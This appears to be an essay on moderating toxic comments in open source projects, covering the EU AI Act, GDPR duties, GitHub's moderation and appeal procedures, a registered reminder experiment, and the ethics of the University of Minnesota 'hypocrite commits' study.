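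Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face or voice. The Commission's guidelines on the ban therefore exclude systems that analyse only what someone wrote, so the ban would not seem to cover a classifier that labels a reviewer "angry" from the text of their comments. The guidelines do treat a system that infers emotions from how someone types as biometric.

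The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data or use the defined term "emotion recognition system", so a worker could argue that it covers text too, but the Act's recitals support the Commission's narrower reading. To be safe, an employer can have the software look for insults rather than moods, since insults are what a project needs to know about. Analysing voices in recorded review meetings to detect anger would be much harder to defend.

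### How GitHub moderates

Tucker, Coogan and Pace (2024), three GitHub employees, write in *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* that GitHub used some automated flagging for spam but relied on human reviewers for other violations. The main reason they give is that code is functional, so if GitHub wrongly removes a library, every program that depends on it may stop working.

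GitHub encourages maintainers to set their own rules and lets them block users, lock discussions and moderate comments. It can also temporarily restrict who may take part in a project if the maintainer asks during a harassment campaign. So a maintainer's bot seems more likely than GitHub itself to run a toxicity classifier on GitHub discussions.

GitHub staff can restrict an account in two main ways. They can "flag" it, which hides everything the user has posted but lets them keep working, or suspend it, which locks the user out but leaves useful contributions visible. *Appeals and other reinstatements* gives public content as a typical reason for hiding an account and treatment of other users as a typical reason for restricting access.

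Human decisions can also penalize the wrong person. In March 2024 an engineer discovered that someone using the name Jia Tan had planted a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression library. According to Tucker and colleagues, GitHub blocked both maintainers' accounts, then quickly unblocked the original maintainer, Lasse Collin, when it became clear that he was not involved. GitHub let him decide whether to restore the project.

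GitHub's *Transparency Center* has reported 8,829 hidden accounts, 182 restricted accounts and 30,371 disabled projects, apparently for 2024. If staff usually restrict accounts for mistreating other people, 182 is a very small number for a platform with over 100 million users. It suggests that maintainers deal with most rudeness themselves, or that most of it goes unaddressed. These totals count accounts and projects, so they don't include comments that maintainers hide.

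Automated scanning detected five accounts. The page lists them beside 16 reports to NCMEC, so the scanning was probably for child abuse material rather than rude comments.

Far more of GitHub's reporting concerns copyright. According to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*, GitHub took down 47,228 projects in response to copyright notices in 2025, about 52% more than in 2024. Almost half of these takedowns came in August and November, which suggests a few bulk complaints about projects with many copies. GitHub announced a further update to its data in September 2026 in *Developer policy update* (Tucker, 2026).

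GitHub's appeal rules exceed the DSA's minimum in some respects. According to GitHub, users have six months to appeal, and humans make every decision. If the staff member who made the original decision wants to reject the appeal, a colleague has to review it independently. GitHub can also replace a measure with a milder one. Someone who accepts that they broke the rules can instead fix the problem, promise to comply and ask for reinstatement.

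But the procedure covers only decisions by GitHub's staff. If a maintainer's bot hides a comment, the contributor can't use the procedure to appeal and would have to persuade the maintainer to restore it.

Projects also keep more moderation records than they used to. Since August 2026, organisations on GitHub have been able to filter their blocked users by reasons such as "Harassment", add private notes and see who imposed each block (GitHub, *Better tools for managing blocked users*, 2026). These tools help volunteer teams act consistently. But a blocked person may be able to use an access request to obtain a note such as "third outburst, probably drunk", so maintainers should write notes assuming that the person will read them.

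### What maintainers want from a bot

Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Nip it in the Bud*, interviewed 14 practitioners from ten open source projects about how they moderate and how bots could help. The practitioners' two main concerns about automation were whether they could adapt the tools to their own community and whether the software would misjudge what people mean.

Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are. The language models available in 2023 were also much weaker than today's, so the accuracy problem may have shrunk. The wish for customisation is less likely to have gone away, because even with a better model, someone must specify whether a particular project allows swearing.

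Customisation also adds to volunteers' legal responsibilities. A maintainer who chooses the categories, the threshold and the action is more clearly a controller than one who switches on a platform's standard filter. Platforms could help by supplying a model contract, a ready-made notice and short default retention periods, so that maintainers can change the moderation settings without having to design the data protection too.

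### The choices for a platform or project

A platform could apply the same rules on threats to every project and let each project decide how to treat swearing, sarcasm and impatience. Many projects would first have to write rules. Tucker and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of public repositories, not counting copies of other projects, had a code of conduct file in July 2024. Most public repositories probably have little discussion to moderate, but if a maintainer installs a bot without written rules, contributors have to guess what it punishes.

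A reminder is usually milder than removal, but less so on GitHub, where a bot has to reply in the discussion and everyone can see that it flagged the contributor as rude. If the bot is wrong, its public reply may embarrass the contributor more than a collapsed comment would. A platform could show the reminder only to the author, which a maintainer's bot can't easily do. Hiding a comment may come too late, because GitHub also emails comments to people who follow a discussion, and the target of a threat may have read it before the bot receives a score.

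Contributors should hear about the bot before they comment. GitHub gives users 30 days' notice of important changes to its terms and has invited public comments on proposed rules, and a project could introduce a bot in much the same way by proposing it in a pull request. The notice itself can be short, with a link to the full privacy information:

> A bot checks pull request comments in this project for insults and threats. It sends the text, without your username, to Example AI in the United States, which returns a score and deletes the text within a day. The bot collapses comments with high scores until a maintainer has read them or 48 hours have passed. You can object to this check, or ask what data we hold about you, by writing to moderation@example.org.

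The 48-hour limit keeps a comment from staying hidden just because the volunteers are busy. The limit would be a bad rule for credible threats, which a maintainer should report to the platform at once. The person the comment insulted should not be the one to review it, if the project has anyone else who can.

Appeals are hardest for the many projects with a single maintainer, who would be reviewing their own bot. Two small projects could agree to hear each other's appeals, or a foundation could hear appeals for all its projects. The platform could also accept appeals against long bans from important projects, where the contributor has the most to lose. Maintainers might reasonably resist this, because a company would then decide whom they have to work with in their spare time. The platform could instead limit itself to correcting the record when a bot misread a comment, and let the maintainer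 decide whether to work with the contributor again.

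## Research and experiments on developers' comments

Much of what is known about toxicity on GitHub comes from academic studies, which also use developers' personal data. A researcher may read public comments to measure toxicity, publish them with labels, or intervene in a live discussion to see how people react. The case for asking permission is weakest for reading, which does not change the discussion. It is stronger for publishing, which can make an old remark much easier to find, and strongest for intervening.

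Ethics committees also ask about consent, but they mean a person's agreement to take part in a study. That is separate from consent as a legal ground for processing personal data under the GDPR. A researcher may need a person's agreement to take part even when relying on another legal ground to process their data.

### Reading comments to measure toxicity

For their large study of pull request comments, Sarker and colleagues also collected public profile information on about 1.3 million users, including full names, email addresses and photos. Liu, an economist at Stockholm University, gathered 231 million code review messages for *Managing by Feedback* (2025), linked developers to their job histories on LinkedIn, and used software to infer gender from profile photos and race from names.

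Research on developers' comments can produce useful findings. Liu found that developers wrote about 43% less new code for their team in the month after receiving toxic feedback and were less likely to stay with their employer over the next two years.

Researchers could not realistically have asked all these developers for consent first. *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity* (2007) made this point when the datasets were far smaller, arguing that a project may have thousands of contributors and that a researcher can't know in advance whose work the analysis will pick out.

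American research rules mostly allow researchers to read developers' public comments without consent. Under the federal definition, which Portland State University reproduces, someone is a "human subject" if a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them, or uses identifiable private information. A public comment is identifiable but not private, so studying it usually falls outside the rules. Universities' guidance can be less clear. Lehigh University's *IRB frequently asked questions* exempts data that are neither private nor identifiable from review by its institutional review board (IRB), or ethics committee, and requires approval for data that are both. A public comment under a real name fits neither category, because it is identifiable but not private.

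The GDPR covers public comments because they are still personal data, but it relaxes some rules for research. Article 5 lets researchers reuse data that someone else collected for another purpose, and keep it for longer than usual. Article 89 requires safeguards that limit the data to what the study needs, such as replacing names with codes. If anonymous data would serve the purpose, researchers must use it. Member states may also let researchers refuse requests for access or correction where granting them would seriously impair the research. A contributor may therefore have weaker rights against a university than against a platform that scored the same comment.

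Researchers still need a legal ground for processing personal data. For public universities this is often the public task, and for other researchers it is usually legitimate interests. Inferring race also requires an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. The exception for data "manifestly made public" fits poorly, since the developer published a name, not their race. The research exception in Article 9(2)(j) fits better, but it needs a basis in European Union or national law. Swedish law requires ethics approval for research on such data.

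Under Article 14 of the GDPR, researchers who take data from a website must normally tell the people concerned within a month. They can skip individual notices that would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research, but they must then protect people in other ways, including by making the information public. Emailing 1.3 million developers would be disproportionate, and many would treat the email as spam. Researchers could instead publish a web page that describes the study and gives a contact address, which takes little effort.

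GitHub's terms are stricter than many researchers may realise. Its acceptable use policies have long let researchers use public, non-personal information if they publish the results in open access, and have banned using information from the service to send unsolicited emails. A comment with a username attached is personal information under European law, so the permission, read literally, covers hardly any study of who is rude to whom, even though GitHub's own interface for downloading data supplies the usernames.

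### The argument that public comments need no consent

A common defence of using public comments freely goes like this:

1. The comments are public.
2. People who post in public expect strangers to read what they write.
3. A researcher may do with a comment whatever any other reader may do.
4. Researchers may therefore collect, label and publish comments without consent.

If a researcher publishes every comment from 3,000 projects with its author's username and a toxicity score, anyone can search for a developer, sort that person's comments by score and read the one rated most toxic in ten years.

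The first premise is mostly true, but some of the comments may no longer be public. Liu took them from GH Archive, which records public activity on GitHub as it happens and, as Liu points out, keeps the original text even if the user deletes it.

The second premise is true but incomplete. *Worse Than Spam* (2017), on how researchers find and contact developers, cites an older observation that open source developers probably never intended their work for research. That alone says little about what they expected, because people can expect things they did not intend. Developers can expect colleagues, passers-by and the occasional recruiter to read a thread, but few would expect a stranger to rank everything they have written by rudeness.

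The argument fails at the third premise. Hardly anyone would look through thousands of ordinary comments to find the same remark, though in principle any reader could. The file also contains a label that GitHub never displayed. If the researcher published every comment that ToxiCR flagged, perhaps 85,000 would be wrongly labelled toxic, and an employer who looked up a name would have no reason to doubt the label.

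A researcher studying developers' comments probably doesn't need GDPR consent, because other legal grounds are available. But each of those grounds requires the use to be necessary, and Article 89 requires data minimisation, so a file searchable by name would be very hard to defend. Most toxicity research doesn't need names. Sarker and colleagues found that people who had written toxic comments before were more likely to do so again. Showing this requires knowing which comments share an author, but researchers can use codes instead of names to do that.

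Researchers still have reason to publish some of their data. Rahman and colleagues used 898 conversations that people had labelled for an earlier study to develop their method for finding doubtful labels, and they offer their own labelled discussions for future research. Without shared data, each team would have to label its own comments, and outsiders couldn't check the quality of the labels.

### How well the safeguards work

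| Safeguard | What it achieves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Removing usernames | Nobody can search the file by name | Pasting a comment into a search box can reveal its author, and comments often name other people |
| Replacing usernames with codes | Researchers can still link one person's comments | If a standard formula turns each name into a code, anyone can run it on a list of usernames and match the results |
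| Paraphrasing quotations | An exact-text search finds nothing | Tools that search by meaning may still find the original |
| Publishing links without the text | Comments that users have deleted drop out | Each link leads straight to the author |
| Giving access on request | The researcher can vet recipients and forbid searches for individuals | It relies on recipients keeping their promises |
| Publishing only statistics | Individuals are very hard to identify | Nobody can check the labels or train a classifier |

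Removing usernames is the weakest of these measures for public comments, because the original is still online. *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity* warned in 2007 that a published piece of open source code could lead a reader to the project and from there to the developer, who might suffer professionally. Searching for a distinctive insult can identify its author in the same way. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. That won't help much here, because any recipient can search for the original comment.

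Paraphrase works better, at least in a paper that quotes a few comments. "Kill the child process, this hack is stupid" could become "a reviewer asked the author to stop a program and mocked the workaround". The researcher can search for the new version before publishing and rewrite it if the original comes up. Paraphrasing is a poor method for a training set because the classifier has to learn from the exact words.

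Members of small communities are harder to anonymize. *Open Source Software Field Research* (2024) describes a team that omits real names and personal identifiers from its publications, yet many people publicly identify themselves as contributors to the project the team manages. A reader who knows the project might guess who said what.

The most defensible way to share a set of toxic comments is probably to publish the statistics, use random codes, and release the text only to researchers who agree not to look anyone up. Before each release, the team could remove comments that users have since deleted.

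### The reminder experiment

Au-Yeung and Liu (2025), in *Timely Feedback and Toxic Communication*, registered a field experiment in which they would intervene in developers' discussions. They describe the setting only as a global online collaboration platform, but they planned to count pull requests, stars and forks, so the platform is almost certainly GitHub.

Every hour, a general-purpose classifier called Detoxify scores new messages, and GPT-4o checks those that score above 0.5 to remove false positives. When a user sends their first toxic message of the trial, a computer randomly assigns them to one of three groups. The first group gets a private reminder that the message may seem rude or disrespectful. The researchers post this reminder in a short-lived thread that tags only the sender, so the platform emails it to them. The second group gets the reminder as a public reply in the original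 discussion, and the third group gets no reminder.

The researchers planned to start on 23 October 2025 and stop after eight weeks, or earlier if each group reached 500 users. They would follow everyone for six weeks, mainly to measure how toxic their messages were, how many they sent and how active they were. They would also measure how much code people submitted and how much of it projects accepted. In a survey, they would ask whether people would pay more for a premium version of the platform that included reminders. The registry entry, last updated on the planned start date, contains no results.

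The Swedish Ethical Review Authority approved the study in August 2025. Users who received a reminder could click a link to opt out, but the registered plan does not include asking for consent beforehand. The control group would get no message, and so presumably no opt-out link. The researchers also planned to study other people in the same threads and projects, most of whom had done nothing wrong, and to use the senders' predicted gender and race in the analysis.

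The researchers have a good reason not to ask for consent first, because people who know they are in a study of rudeness will watch their language, and those who refuse may be the ones whose behaviour matters most. But that doesn't justify saying nothing once the six weeks are over. The plan doesn't mention contacting the control group afterwards, although researchers who can send up to 1,000 reminders could also send 500 messages explaining the study and offering to delete people's data.

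### What a public reminder does to the person reminded

Unlike a private reminder, a public one embarrasses the recipient in front of colleagues, and a recruiter looking at the account a year later may still see it. Some people will apologise, but others will argue with the reminder, and the discussion will shift from the code to them.

If one flag in twenty were wrong, 25 of the 500 people in the public group would receive a public rebuke for an acceptable comment. Reading those 500 messages before replying would take a person about four hours, at half a minute each. The researchers could also delete the public reminders when the study ends, to limit how long they stay visible.

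Deletion might not remove every trace, even of the private reminders. If the short-lived threads were in a public repository, GH Archive would normally have recorded them, so the reminders would be less private than they looked.

Public reminders may also help, because the target of an insult sees that someone objected and other readers learn what the project expects. An earlier experiment, *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke white men who had harassed others with racist slurs. Those rebuked by an account that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers used significantly fewer slurs afterwards. The effect depended on who seemed to be speaking, so a reminder from an unknown account may do little on GitHub. Racist harassment is also much worse than calling a hack stupid, so it was easier to justify rebuking those men without their consent.

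The strongest argument for including the public group is that it would show whether private reminders work as well as public ones. If they do, no platform has a good reason to embarrass people. An American ethics board might still hesitate. Henry Ford College's *Exempt Categories* (2024), for example, does not exempt research from committee review if it may cause more discomfort than daily life does or may involve deception.

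### The "hypocrite commits" study

In August 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether they could get flawed code past the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They wrote "hypocrite commits", small patches that appeared to fix one problem but introduced another, and sent them under false names.

The team sent five patches from two invented accounts, according to LWN's count, quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. One was unrelated to the study, and another was correct by accident. The maintainers accepted none of the other three. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts only the study's four patches and says none passed review.

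Reviewers for a leading security conference scored the resulting paper in the top 5% of submissions, according to Corbet (2021) in *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper*. In a letter titled *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, outside researchers told the conference's chairs that the team appeared to have experimented on developers.

The dispute became much bigger in April 2021, when the university's researchers sent five more patches. These came from a separate project and were sent in good faith, but they were poor. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought they were another test and banned the whole university from contributing. The university suspended the research, and the team apologised and withdrew the paper. Kernel developers then rechecked the university's earlier patches and kept most of them. The Linux Foundation's advisory board thanked 85 developers for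 the review, according to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

The suspicion also hurt people who had not deceived anyone. Machek (2021), a kernel developer, wrote on the project's mailing list that the university had not acted deceptively in 2021, and asked whether the kernel community owed it an apology too.

The university's ethics board considered the study only after the controversy became public, and concluded that this kind of project did not need its review, according to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021). Michael Oakes, the university's incoming interim vice-president for research, defended that position and thought oversight belonged with the computer science department. But he agreed that the researchers should have asked Linux for permission.

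The wording of the federal definition gives some support to the board's view that this was not human subjects research. The definition covers people *about whom* a researcher obtains information, and the team could say it was studying a review process. But that process consisted of people reading patches, and the study measured whether they would notice the flaws. The study clearly qualifies as human subjects research under Lehigh's guidance, which includes any collection of data through interaction with people.

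Developers argued about this in the comments on LWN's article. One compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff, and thought that calling them human experiments trivialised real abuses. Another replied that someone senior approves a phishing test and that staff have usually accepted such checks as part of the job. A researcher who had complained to the conference added that wasted time is also a harm.

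The phishing comparison suggests how the team could have done the study properly. Someone in charge of the kernel could have approved it and ensured that no flawed patch went further, while the individual reviewers remained unaware. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) proposes conditions for deception in security research that support this approach. The study's value must justify the deception, bystanders should face little or no harm, and researchers should use a controlled experiment where feasible. Even with approval, the reviewers would have lost time without agreeing to it, so the researchers would have owed them an explanation afterwards.

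The Linux kernel documentation now includes *Researcher Guidelines*, which permit research based entirely on public sources, including mailing list posts, but require developers' explicit agreement and full disclosure for any experiment on their behaviour. Au-Yeung and Liu's reminders involve much less deception than the false patches, but sending them to kernel developers would break that rule too.

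A compromise would be to ask projects before involving their contributors. Maintainers can't consent for everyone who comments, but they can refuse an experiment or announce it so that contributors who see the announcement can opt out beforehand. *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software* (2023), a study begun soon after the Minnesota affair, asked projects to post a notice about the research, even though the largest had more than 1,200 contributors. Some maintainers thought this was overly cautious because their projects were already open. They were probably right about a study that only observed them, but an experimenter who plans to reply to strangers about their behavior should post at least the same notice first.
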